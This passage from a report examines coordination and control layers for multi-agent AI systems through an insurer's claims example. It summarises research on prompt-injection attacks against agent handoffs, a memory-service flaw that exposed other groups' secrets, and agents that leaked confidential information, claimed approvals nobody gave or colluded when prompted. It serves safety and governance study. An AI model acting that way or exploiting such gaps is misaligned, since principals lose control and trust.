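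The check cut violations from 56.2% to 14.6%, but 43.8% of decisions were correct with or without it. It reduced violations by turning wrong decisions into refusals. That is an improvement for a bank transfer, provided the refused cases go to a person. An insurer whose system declined to decide 40% of claims would still need many people to handle them.

Code checked the agents' decisions more accurately than a language model did. Of 61 wrong decisions the agents made under attack, code flagged 78.7% and the model flagged 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the model's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than code's. Code can check a requirement like "pay no more than $4,000" but not "treat the claimant fairly", because only the first translates into a precise rule.

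Most of the remaining danger came from the list of requirements. The agent recorded the most important requirement correctly in only 80.9% of its lists. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no decision broke a requirement, although the system still refused to act in 39.6% of runs without an attacker. A malicious line that reached the agent before it wrote the list raised violations from 14.6% to 37.5%. The same attack raised them to 63.9% and 97.2% on two other models, and in each of these cases the software had signed a list that was already wrong.

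The results for those two models also suggest that the check may not always be worth having. Without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in one of 36 tasks with a plain form and in four with the signed list. Gemma-4-12b did so in three and six tasks, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues did not test them statistically. Still, a check can't help much if a model rarely breaks requirements. Signing has a clearer benefit when somebody alters the handoff in transit between agents. With Qwen3-8B, this attack led to violations in 91.7% of runs with the plain form and none with the signed list, because the software detected the change and refused to continue.

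### Rollback and the authority to stop

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning to it. Suppose the claims system saves a checkpoint every hour. At 10:20 a faulty update makes the intake agent misread dates, and a manager notices at 12:40. The manager has to restore the 10:00 checkpoint, because those from 11:00 and 12:00 already contain wrong dates. The team loses the correct work it did after 10:00, unless somebody can separate it from the faulty work.

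Rollback restores the insurer's records, but not money the bank has already sent. Reid and colleagues therefore pair it with a cancellation window, such as a one-day hold on payments, so that the manager can cancel those based on wrong dates. They don't report any measured effect of these measures. Ding and colleagues found rollback rare in the systems they surveyed, and they warn that it gives attackers a new target. For example, someone who could trigger a rollback might remove an investigator's fraud warning from a claim file by restoring an earlier version.

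The manager also needs permission to use these tools. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be authorized to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual work. A reviewer who can only approve requests can do little if something goes wrong elsewhere in the system.

People also have to notice the problem, which becomes harder as requests increase. A reviewer who approves 300 payments a day may stop reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors into the approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, which would show an insurer whether its control layer works in practice.

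### Limits on the number of agents

If agents can create other agents, their number can grow quickly. Suppose the assessment agent may create five sub-agents, each of these may create five more, and so on for three levels. The total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents,

although none of them has exceeded its own limit of five. Reid and colleagues recommend limits for the whole platform on the number of sub-agents running at once, the rate of their requests, and their use of resources. With a platform limit of 20, software would refuse to start the 21st agent, whichever agent asked for it.

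They present these limits as a way to contain the damage from sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops, but again report no measured effect. The closest evidence is Heng's small test with TeamBench, where enforcing a joint limit on commands worked better than showing agents the total. That test limited commands, whereas a limit on the number of agents would not restrict what each one does. Twenty agents could still send 2,000 payments, so the insurer would need a separate limit on payments. Setting the limit on agents too low can also block a useful one, such as an agent that checks for fraud.

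### MemClaw, a governed shared memory

A shared memory service can take on parts of both layers. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe MemClaw, a service in which groups of agents store and find entries. They model a system of this kind as

F = (A, M, G, P, T).

- A is the set of agents.
- M is the memory they share.
- G is the set of rules about access.
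- P is the provenance of the entries.
- T is the order of entries in time, with rules for when a newer entry replaces an older one.

In this report's terms, G and P belong to the control layer, and T belongs to the coordination layer. The model has no part that assigns tasks or stops an agent, so a company would need other software to do these things.

Each write to the memory is a set of five items, w = (a, c, s, t, p). If the assessment agent corrects the sum for a claim, the items might be as follows.

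| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| a, the agent that writes | Assessment agent |
| c, the content | Claim 1042: sum owed is $4,000 |
| s, the scope, or who may see it | Claims team |
| t, its place in time | 10:05:10 |
| p, its provenance | Policy database |

In MemClaw, each memory entry has a scope, which can be one agent, a group of agents, or the customer's whole account. The central rule is that agent a can receive an entry with scope s only if auth(a, s, G) is true, meaning that the rules G entitle a to see entries with that scope. The rule must hold for every way of reading the memory, because one unguarded path is enough to break it.

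Suppose the payment agent searches for the sum owed on claim 1042. Retrieval has five steps.

1. Find candidates whose meaning resembles the query. These might include the old sum, the corrected sum, and a private note by the fraud investigator.
2. Remove candidates the agent may not see, in this case the private note.
3. Resolve conflicts over time, so that the corrected sum replaces the old one.
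4. Attach each entry's provenance.
5. Rank the remaining entries and deliver them.

A conventional memory search selects entries only by how closely they resemble the query. It could return all three, and the payment agent would have to work out which to use.

### What the tests found

Margalit and colleagues tested the live service on 30 May 2026. To test provenance, they stored 50 chains of four entries, with each entry after the first derived from the one before it, and traced every chain from its last entry to its first. All 50 chains were complete, with the correct writer recorded at each step. They had to stay below the service's limit of ten writes a second because earlier runs that exceeded it had lost parts of some chains.

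The result shows that MemClaw preserves the links it receives. The test program supplied the link from each entry to its source, so the result provides little evidence about whether working agents would record their sources correctly.

The researchers tested the scope rule with four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and all 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets. An agent could fetch an entry directly if it had the entry's identification number, and an agent with a low trust level read another group's entry this way. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only whether the entry belonged to the same customer account. The company fixed the fault the next day. In a new test, the service refused all 36 direct reads that the rules forbade and allowed all 48 that they permitted.

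Searching had a different problem. Of 164 searches for secrets outside the agent's scope, 72 returned the secret. Margalit and colleagues describe this as partial enforcement, in which the search both filters by group and ranks by similarity. A simpler possibility is that the search ignored the boundaries between groups and hid private entries even from their owners. The totals fit this, since exactly 72 of the 164 searches were for another group's shared secret. Four of the 28 permitted searches failed to find the entry, and exactly four of the 28 were for the agent's own private secret. But this explanation is only inferred from the totals, and it is hard to reconcile with another test, in which 80 searches from outside a group found none of its entries. The repair concerned direct reads, and the paper reports no new test of these searches.

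A further test showed one part of the service interfering with another. Before storing an entry, MemClaw runs a filter that rejects near-duplicates. After storing it, MemClaw runs a detector that recognises when two entries contradict each other and marks the older one as outdated. "Claim 1042: sum owed is $3,500" and "Claim 1042: sum owed is $4,000" have almost the same wording, so the filter could reject the correction before the detector sees it. The old sum would then stay in the memory as the current one.

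The researchers tried to store 400 entries, made up of 200 contradictory pairs. The filter rejected 206 of them. In 90 pairs, both entries got through, and the detector resolved all 90 correctly. Some rejections happened because the test sentences were too similar, and the researchers could not separate these from the rest. Real agents with more varied wording might therefore lose fewer corrections. Margalit and colleagues propose running the detector first when an entry states its subject and value in a structured form.

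The service notifies an agent when it rejects an entry. An assessment agent could then rephrase the correction or ask for help, but if it ignored the rejection, it would go on as if it had corrected the sum.

Three of the five researchers work at Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw, so they were measuring their own service. They reported its faults and published their test software and logs, which makes the work easier to check. But they had no baseline, such as the same agents with an ordinary database, so the study cannot show that MemClaw makes agents safer than a simpler memory would. They also used a single customer account and did not test whether one customer's agents could read another's entries.

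### Do safe teams need explicit layers?

Every team of agents needs rules for who does what and what each agent may do. An insurer can write these rules into the agents' instructions, build them into the programs the agents use, or buy a separate service. The claim that teams need explicit layers is much stronger if it means only that software outside the model should enforce some of the rules than if it means that each team needs one product dedicated to coordination and another to control.

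Good evidence supports the weaker requirement in particular cases. Locks prevented agents from acting on outdated entries in Khan's tests, software kept Heng's agents within their command limit, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, code caught more violations than a model did. In all three cases, the rule was exact enough to write as code. When a rule is not, as with an unfair but lawful assessment, a layer can pause the work and call a person but cannot make the judgement.

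None of these studies compares a complete set of layers with the alternatives an insurer has, such as a better model, a single agent, or a person who approves every payment. They mostly measure rule violations and outdated entries, and nobody has measured whether teams with both layers harm fewer people. The results with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b suggest that adding a check to a competent model may help little when nobody is attacking it.

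The claims team could therefore use a modest design in which the program that sends money checks the version of the file, the assessment, the account and the payment limit, and managers can turn the program off. This is far simpler than a platform that supervises everything the agents say to each other, and it protects the payment, which is the hardest act to reverse. It would not protect the claimant's medical details or stop a wrongful refusal, so the insurer would have to consider those separately.

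### Costs and dangers of a central layer

If every agent depends on one service, its failure affects them all. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the insurer has to decide in advance what happens during those hours. Stopping payments leaves a claimant with a flooded kitchen waiting, but continuing them without checks gives an attacker a reason to cause the failure. A sensible compromise is to stop irreversible actions and let agents continue work that somebody can correct later, such as sorting documents.

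Checks also take time and money. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the signed list and the model checker each used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the unchecked form when no attacker was present. In its strictest mode, MemClaw usually took about 1.8 seconds to store an entry, but the slowest 1% of writes took 19 seconds or more when many agents were writing. The usual delay matters little to an agent that spends 30 seconds generating text, but a 19-second delay could matter if other agents are waiting for the entry.

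The layer also concentrates power in whoever runs it, who can decide which version of a record counts, which agents may act, and what the log contains. An administrator who can change every permission could undo the separation of assessment from payment. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the orchestrator or the software that signs and checks the list, so their results do not show that a system is protected against this. Dividing the power helps. For example, one department could manage the permissions while another keeps the log, and auditors could compare both with the bank's own statements.

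A deeper objection is that the layer is itself a shared memory. Its permissions, locks and logs are records that many agents rely on, and they can be outdated or false like any others. In MemClaw, a missing check exposed entries to the wrong agents, and a filter meant to keep the memory tidy could preserve an old value. An insurer that adds such a service moves some of its trust from the agents to the service.

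The move can still be worthwhile because fixed code is easier to test than a language model. The code behind MemClaw's direct reads applied a fixed rule, so the researchers could trace the fault to one function and confirm the repair with 96 further reads. When a language model ignores an instruction in some conversations, there is no single line of code to fix. This advantage shrinks as the layer grows and largely disappears if the layer uses a language model to make decisions.

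### Central and decentralised coordination

In central coordination, one orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts, tracks progress, and decides when to change the plan or stop. *InconLens* (2026) describes this as one of the most widely used designs and notes that the orchestrator keeps a view of the whole task. Agents in a decentralised system work these things out among themselves, for example by exchanging proposals over several rounds.

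The best argument for a centre is that somebody has to see the whole to notice when the parts do not fit. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and a single surviving error spoils the result. Without a check, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

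If a central agent catches each error with probability d, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With ten agents that each have a 2% error rate, the unchecked team fails about 18% of the time. If the central agent catches three quarters of the errors, the team fails about 5% of the time. This assumes that the central agent makes no errors of its own and does not share the workers' blind spots. If it misread the original request, every part of the work would be wrong.

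The paper also cites measured error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. These numbers are hard to interpret because researchers use "error amplification" in more than one way. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ratio of a team's error rate to a single agent's from an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A ratio of 17.2 between error rates is possible only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. Independent agents also do not coordinate, so the comparison is not evidence about agents that check one another's work.

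The case for decentralised coordination is strongest when the central orchestrator is likely to be wrong, slow or unavailable. The agent that has seen the photographs may be better able than an orchestrator to choose which expert to ask. If one agent fails, the others can continue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also summarises an experiment in which teams of equals coped far better with faulty messages than chains and hierarchies did, because correct evidence could travel by more than one route.

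That openness has drawbacks. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 links between pairs, while ten workers around an orchestrator have ten. Falsehoods can also spread through the extra links, as the invented contact list did in the AI Village. Nobody in a team of equals is automatically responsible for tracking a total, such as the day's payments.

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats the choice as a continuous scale by varying how much an orchestrator leaves to the agents below it. Some kinds of task had a clearly better setting, while for others the setting made little difference. No setting was best for every kind of task, so a company has to test the choice on its own work.

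The insurer can also design each layer differently. Its assessment agents could decide among themselves which agent takes each claim, while a single program controls access to the bank. A poor division of work would then waste time without weakening the check on payments. The agents would still need a shared record of who has taken which claim, with a lock so that two agents cannot take the same one.

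### Fixed workflows

The insurer could also avoid most of the coordination problem by fixing the steps in advance. An ordinary program would use a language model first to extract the date and amount from the claimant's letter, then to match the damage to a section of the policy. The program would then calculate the sum and send the payment if it is below a limit. The model has no tools, cannot change the order of the steps, and cannot create other agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider a fixed workflow like this before they build an autonomous agent.

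There is a strong case for a program with fixed steps, because engineers can test each step separately and list everything the program can do. Reid and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment requires such a list, and that many multi-agent systems never get beyond trials because assessors cannot approve behaviour they cannot describe. They also found it unclear whether highly autonomous agents have a viable use in dealing with customers. Fixed steps work well for the tasks companies do give to customer-facing systems, such as extracting information from documents and answering standard questions.

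A workflow fails when a case does not fit its steps. For example, a claimant may report a burst pipe, but the photographs show that a neighbour's builder drilled through it. The workflow would pay the wrong claim or stop, while an agent could contact the neighbour's insurer. Adding a branch for every such case eventually produces a program that nobody fully understands.

A fixed workflow still needs coordination and control. Its program sets the order of the steps, which makes it a simple coordination layer, but two copies of it can still open the same claim and pay it twice. Someone must also be able to stop it when a forged invoice gets through. Because agents cannot change the plan, the workflow avoids many of the failures that more elaborate layers exist to catch. The insurer could use it for ordinary burst-pipe claims and give unusual claims to agents or staff, so only those would need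 the more expensive checks.

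## Who governs agents that no single organisation controls

An insurer can decide the steps of its own workflow, set its own agents' permissions and switch those agents off, but it has no such control over an agent that a repair firm or a customer runs. Once an outside agent takes part in handling a claim, the safety of the whole system depends partly on whoever runs that agent and on whatever rules bind them.

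### Three levels of common governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. This gives three levels.

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent. The claims team has mostly been at this level so far.
- Federated governance: several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. They may write the rules together, or one party, such as an online marketplace, may set them for everyone.
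- Open environments: agents meet over public infrastructure that no central authority governs, and any common rules are voluntary.

Trust has a different basis at each level. An insurer can trust its own agents because it knows where they came from, and a partner's agent because an agreement binds the partner. With a stranger's agent, it has to either verify each claim or act without trusting it.

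The level does not depend on how capable the agents are or who built them. If the insurer rents its assessment agent from a supplier, Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as jointly running one agent, and the insurer still governs the whole system.

They also write that an organisation enters a level by deciding where to deploy. This is only partly true for an insurer, because a customer who starts using a personal agent can put the insurer in an open environment it never decided to enter.

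### A repair firm's agent joins the claim

Suppose the insurer lets a repair firm connect an agent that sends quotes, reports progress and submits invoices, under a contract between the two companies. The insurer can no longer read the instructions of every agent working on the claim, and its logs don't cover the firm's systems. It cannot test the complete system alone, because it has no copy of the firm's agent. If both companies use the same model, their agents may share blind spots without either company knowing.

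The agents may also use the same word differently. The firm's agent marks a job "complete" when the leak has stopped. The payment agent takes this to mean that the firm has also repaired the wall, so it releases the final payment. A form with a "job status" field would not prevent the mistake, because each agent would use the field correctly by its own company's definition.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of an agent that negotiates for several days to buy server hardware, with a limit of $20,000. Partway through, a manager lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, the manager could cancel the order. When the seller is a separate organisation, it has a deal and may already be acting on it, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's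 dispute process. Leaks are even harder to undo. If the assessment agent sends a claimant's medical details to the repair firm, the insurer can ask the firm to delete them but cannot delete them itself.

An agreement can restore some of this control. The companies can define "complete", test their agents together, and require both agents to confirm the terms of a deal before it takes effect. They can also delay each deal long enough for a person to cancel it.

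Some rules work only if they bind every organisation. After a storm, for example, the agents of five insurers might compete for the same few plumbers. An insurer whose agents book only the visits they need will wait behind insurers whose agents book every free slot. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not protect a shared resource like the plumbers' time, and that the common framework has to enforce limits.

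They compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework for both. Much of the equivalent framework for agents is missing. If the insurer and the repair firm buy their agents from different suppliers, the suppliers may implement identity standards in incompatible ways, and no institution is clearly responsible for making the two systems work together.

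### A customer's agent joins the claim

Next, the claimant sends a personal agent to ask when the insurer will pay. If she logs in and accepts the insurer's terms of use, those terms can cover her agent, much as the contract covers the repair firm's agent. But if an agent writes through the public web form, the insurer may not know whom it represents or even that it is an agent. The insurer cannot force agents to declare themselves, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles websites use to identify humans.

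| What the insurer wants to do | Its own agents | The repair firm's agent | An unknown customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its instructions and logs | Yes | Only what the agreement makes the firm share | No |
| Find out who is responsible for it | From the insurer's records | From a shared identity system | Only if it has a credential the insurer trusts |
| Test it with the rest of the system | Yes | Jointly with the firm | Only by simulating such agents |
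| Stop it | Yes | Disconnect it and ask the firm to stop it | Block it, though it may return under another name |
| Reverse a mistake | Within its own systems | Through a cancellation period or dispute process | Only if it can find the person responsible |

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in an open environment. The first is for an organisation to restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile stranger could do little with it. The intake agent might answer standard questions and accept documents, but be unable to change an account number. This makes the agent safer but less useful, because it would have to pass any unusual request to a person.

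Alternatively, the agent can keep broad powers but deal only with agents that prove they follow the same voluntary standards. This is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain. It depends on public services that check identities and reputations, and these services are still immature. An insurer that handles money and medical records therefore has good reason to choose the restricted agent for now.

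### Proving whom an agent represents

A useful agent ID links a running agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them. Websites once had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections. Let's Encrypt solved it by issuing certificates automatically and for free, so nearly every site could get one. Nobody has both the standing and the funding to issue agent IDs in the same way.

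There is also no reliable way to cancel a credential without a central service to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Payment companies have built part of what is missing. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. It does not cover things agents do other than card payments, such as sending a letter to an insurer.

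If IDs do not lead back to principals, one party can pose as many, which is known as a Sybil attack. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents is not dishonest in itself, but a repair firm could create 50 false customers to praise its work, and an insurer's agent that counted the reviews would trust the firm. If every ID led to a principal, the insurer's agent could count all 50 reviews as one opinion.

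Even a genuine ID shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is reliable. AI Frontiers proposes pairing agent IDs with "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. The proposals draw on a workshop that the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, hosted in August 2026.

### Failures between agents with private information

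*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents fail when they work for different principals. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, with private documents, tools and instructions. It could find other agents in a directory and exchange messages with them, but could not open their files. The agents shared the same interests in some scenarios, such as preparing a legal document, and had partly or fully opposed interests in others, such as negotiating a contract.

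The researchers separately judged what the software recorded, whether the final result was correct, and how each agent behaved towards its principal and the rules. They derived 20 failure modes from the traces and sorted them into four groups.

- Discovery and delegation: an agent does not ask another agent that could help, or changes the limits of a task when passing it on.
- Grounding and consistency: an agent is wrong about what another one has, or the two sides file records that disagree.
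- Verification: an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- Conduct and fidelity: an agent acts against its principal's legitimate interests or breaks the rules, for example by revealing private information or claiming an approval that nobody gave.

How the researchers worded the task strongly affected whether agents contacted one another. Agents usually asked for documents another agent held if the task named them, but otherwise they often asked nobody, even though they had the directory. One agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although it had never contacted the agent that held the report. Similarly, the assessment agent might reject a claim for lack of a plumber's report that the repair firm's agent would have sent on request.

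The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Reliable checks happened only where software required them. Access limits partly explain the lack of source checks, since in some scenarios only one agent could browse the web and the others could not have repeated its searches. But agents also failed to act on contradictions they had noticed. A merchant told one shopping agent that an item was out of stock, while a warehouse record showed units available. The agent noted the conflict but gave up on the purchase anyway.

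Agents often behaved badly even when their results were correct. In a dispute over poor service, the client's agent and the vendor's agent both filed a settlement of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault and scored four out of ten for conduct. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each agent against its own principal's instructions. The insurer could not learn from a joint score that its agent had revealed the most the insurer was willing to pay for a repair.

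Some models colluded in almost every market when prompted to, but none did so unprompted, which is mildly reassuring.

Software did much of the labelling, and people checked the labels that mattered most. The researchers ran each company's models in software suited to those models, so they cannot fully separate the model's effect from the software's. They claim to show which failures occur but not how often they occur.

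### Finding who caused a failure

Attribution means establishing which agents caused an outcome and who is responsible for them. Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why it can fail.

Records of what the agents did may be incomplete. Suppose an insurer pays a repair bill into the wrong account. The insurer can see from its log that the account number came from the repair firm's agent, but the firm kept no log, so nobody can tell where that agent got the number.

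Even with complete records, investigators can sometimes disagree about which failure mattered most. The repair firm's agent might have sent two account numbers, the intake agent might have chosen the older one, and the payment agent might have ignored a mismatch with the firm's name. Any of the three agents could have prevented the mistake.

Harm can also occur without a decisive step. Suppose that after a storm, the agents of 20 insurers notice that repair prices are rising, and each books plumbers earlier to avoid paying more. Each booking is sensible, but together they push prices up further, and people without insurance can no longer afford repairs. Removing any one insurer's agents would have changed little. Even with perfect logs, investigators could explain how the prices rose but could attribute the harm only to the group.

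Investigators may know which agent caused a problem but not who it was acting for. A repair firm's agent might serve 30 customers at once without recording which customer each action was for.

Better logs help when evidence is missing or unclear. Each organisation can record its own agents' actions and cryptographically sign the records, and a shared identity system can connect them across organisations. The signature commits the organisation to its record and reveals later changes, but it does not prove that the record was true when it was signed.

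Srinivasan (2026) proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, who developed that agent, what instructions it received and what it produced. Courts could use this evidence to decide whether several developers share liability for the same harm. The logs would also contain claimants' private details, so any rule requiring them would need to limit who may read them.

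Organisations can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. An insurer, for example, could name a manager who answers for every payment, and its contract with a repair firm could divide losses when nobody can establish the cause. Claimants would then not have to wait for an investigation, although engineers would still need one to stop the fault recurring.

### Why human review saturates

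Human review is a common answer to these problems, but the work grows with the number of agents. Suppose N agents each take a actions an hour, a person must review a share f of them, and each review takes t minutes. The number of people who must review without a break is

N × a × f × t / 60.

If 30 agents each take 20 actions an hour, and one action in ten needs a five-minute review, the insurer needs five reviewers. With 300 agents, it needs 50. If it still has only five, they have 30 seconds for each decision.

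The formula probably underestimates how much work review takes, because a reviewer may have to understand an exchange between agents as well as a single action. For example, the reasons for a payment may be spread across the contexts of three agents, with no log that combines them.

People also review less carefully as requests increase. Reid and colleagues draw on older automation research, which found that people come to trust automated results and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and over time they can lose the skills to spot mistakes. This can go on for months before a serious error gets through.

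A limit on each reviewer's workload can help, but only if somebody measures the quality of the reviews. The insurer could track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, and how often they reject or escalate one. It could also compare the decisions reviewers make when they have plenty of time with those they make at a normal workload. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day but 11 on a busy one, the limit is too high. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number, and the right one would differ between a $200 invoice and a disputed fire claim. Software also has to slow the agents when the queue reaches the limit, or the limit will have no effect.

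The insurer can reduce the queue by letting software approve low-risk, reversible actions and sending the rest to people. Sorting actions one by one would still miss a large claim that agents had split into smaller ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some ordinary cases for people to decide, so that they keep their skills.

The insurer's limit applies only to its own agents. A customer's agent can send hundreds of messages an hour at almost no cost, so the insurer also has to limit how many it accepts. When agents on both sides can make binding commitments for their principals, they may conclude a deal before a reviewer sees it, unless the system makes them wait.

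### Five areas for action

The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 *New Memo* proposes action in five areas. The proposals are based on a workshop the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation.

- Identify: create standard agent IDs, registries of models, and infrastructure for attributing actions. The insurer could then find out who runs the agent that sent an invoice.
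- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict. The insurer and several repair firms could run their agents together on invented claims.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act. Software could suspend payments if many agents suddenly changed account numbers.
- Report: identify and report incidents before they spread. A repair firm that found a malicious instruction in its agent's memory would warn the insurers it works with.
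- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour. The insurer could refuse to connect to any repair firm that keeps no logs.

It is less clear who should do each of these things. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), which describes a later seminar on the proposals, lists this as a question for discussion. A contract can divide most of the tasks between an insurer and a repair firm, but nobody has comparable authority over the agents that customers choose for themselves.

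Insurance may also be a weaker incentive than the memo suggests. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkeley were seeking to exclude liabilities arising from systemic AI risks. An insurer can reward careful customers with lower prices only if it is willing to cover them.

### Reporting incidents across organisations

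*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. An insurer that catches a forged invoice before paying it might have nothing to report, but sharing the method could protect other insurers.

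Companies have little reason to volunteer such information. Reid and colleagues observe that the main public databases record harms only after they become public, and that many failures discovered internally stay secret because companies worry about their reputations. A common format might make sharing easier. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way to Report AI* describes a proposed format for agent incidents, backed by companies including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike and modelled on reporting in cybersecurity and aviation. A common format makes reports easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to file them.

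Some incidents are visible only when several organisations combine what they know. Ten insurers might each see one odd invoice and dismiss it, while the ten invoices together would reveal an instruction spreading from agent to agent. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* argues that monitoring has to cover groups of agents as well as individual ones.

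An incident can also cross borders. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. They propose a common set that would still let each country respond under its own laws.

### What present rules cover

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines for this article for assuming that a single system causes an incident through a single event. Under that assumption, the reporting requirement might not cover pricing programs that raise prices by reacting to each other, or a cyberattack split into tasks that each look harmless, like the one a state-linked group carried out using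 Anthropic's Claude in 2025. The critics want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to let whistleblowers, researchers and other outsiders report incidents.

Their criticism concerns a draft, so it may not apply to the final guidelines. The Act itself, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers incidents that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. An authority could therefore count an incident even if the system was only one of several causes. Harm with no decisive step would still be difficult, because somebody has to connect it to a particular system.

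The timetable has changed too. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, the claims team might have nothing to report, because paying for a burst pipe is not a high-risk use under the 2024 text. In insurance, the only high-risk uses it lists are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

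Other recent documents give advice but impose no legal duties. Reid and colleagues list three from 2026 as guidance on governing single agents: Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* from the Australian Signals Directorate and its intelligence partners, and the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks.

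Parts of this guidance are still useful when agents interact. Reid and colleagues cite the Singapore framework for giving agents their own place in a company's identity system, labelling data with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping where that data crosses borders. They cite OWASP for its advice to recheck authority at every privileged action and its warning that attackers can exploit different readings of the same term. An insurer can follow all this advice for its own agents but cannot make a customer's agent follow any of it.

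### Extending old rules or writing new ones

Organisations already manage people's mistakes by limiting what each employee may do, separating approval from payment, keeping records and checking their suppliers. Reid and colleagues think companies can extend these practices to agents without reinventing them. The Australian government's summary of their report goes further and states that none of the failures is entirely new, although agents make them faster and more widespread.

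Existing law also gives the claimant a protection that new rules could weaken. She has a contract with the insurer, so if it underpays her, she can demand the money without finding out which agent made the mistake. The insurer can then recover its loss from the repair firm under their own contract. A law that treated agents as legal persons, a possibility AI Frontiers examines, might let a company shift the blame to software that has no assets to pay her with.

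But Reid and colleagues call some failures new because the old practices rely on facts about people that do not hold for agents. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent as it does an employee. Unlike employees, who make different mistakes, 500 copies of an agent can make the same one on the same morning. A manager can usually question an employee before much damage occurs, but agents may have finished hundreds of payments by then.

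The old rules also depend on the parties being able to find each other. Under them, the insurer has little recourse against an agent with no known principal, and the claimant has no clear person to sue when 20 insurers' agents drive up prices together. No single company can stop a fault that is spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues note that the operators have no forum for stopping it jointly and may lack the legal protection to do so.

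New rules therefore seem most useful where no contract connects the parties. The proposals overlap considerably. Srinivasan wants standard agent identities and handoff logs, while Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes model registries, unique system IDs and central incident reporting. The article also uses maritime law as a model for cooperation between countries and suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point.

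Reid and colleagues leave the choice of legal rules to lawyers and regulators, but argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on something else. However, if regulators act early and choose a poor identity standard, insurers and repair firms will build their agents around it and have little reason to switch when a better one appears.
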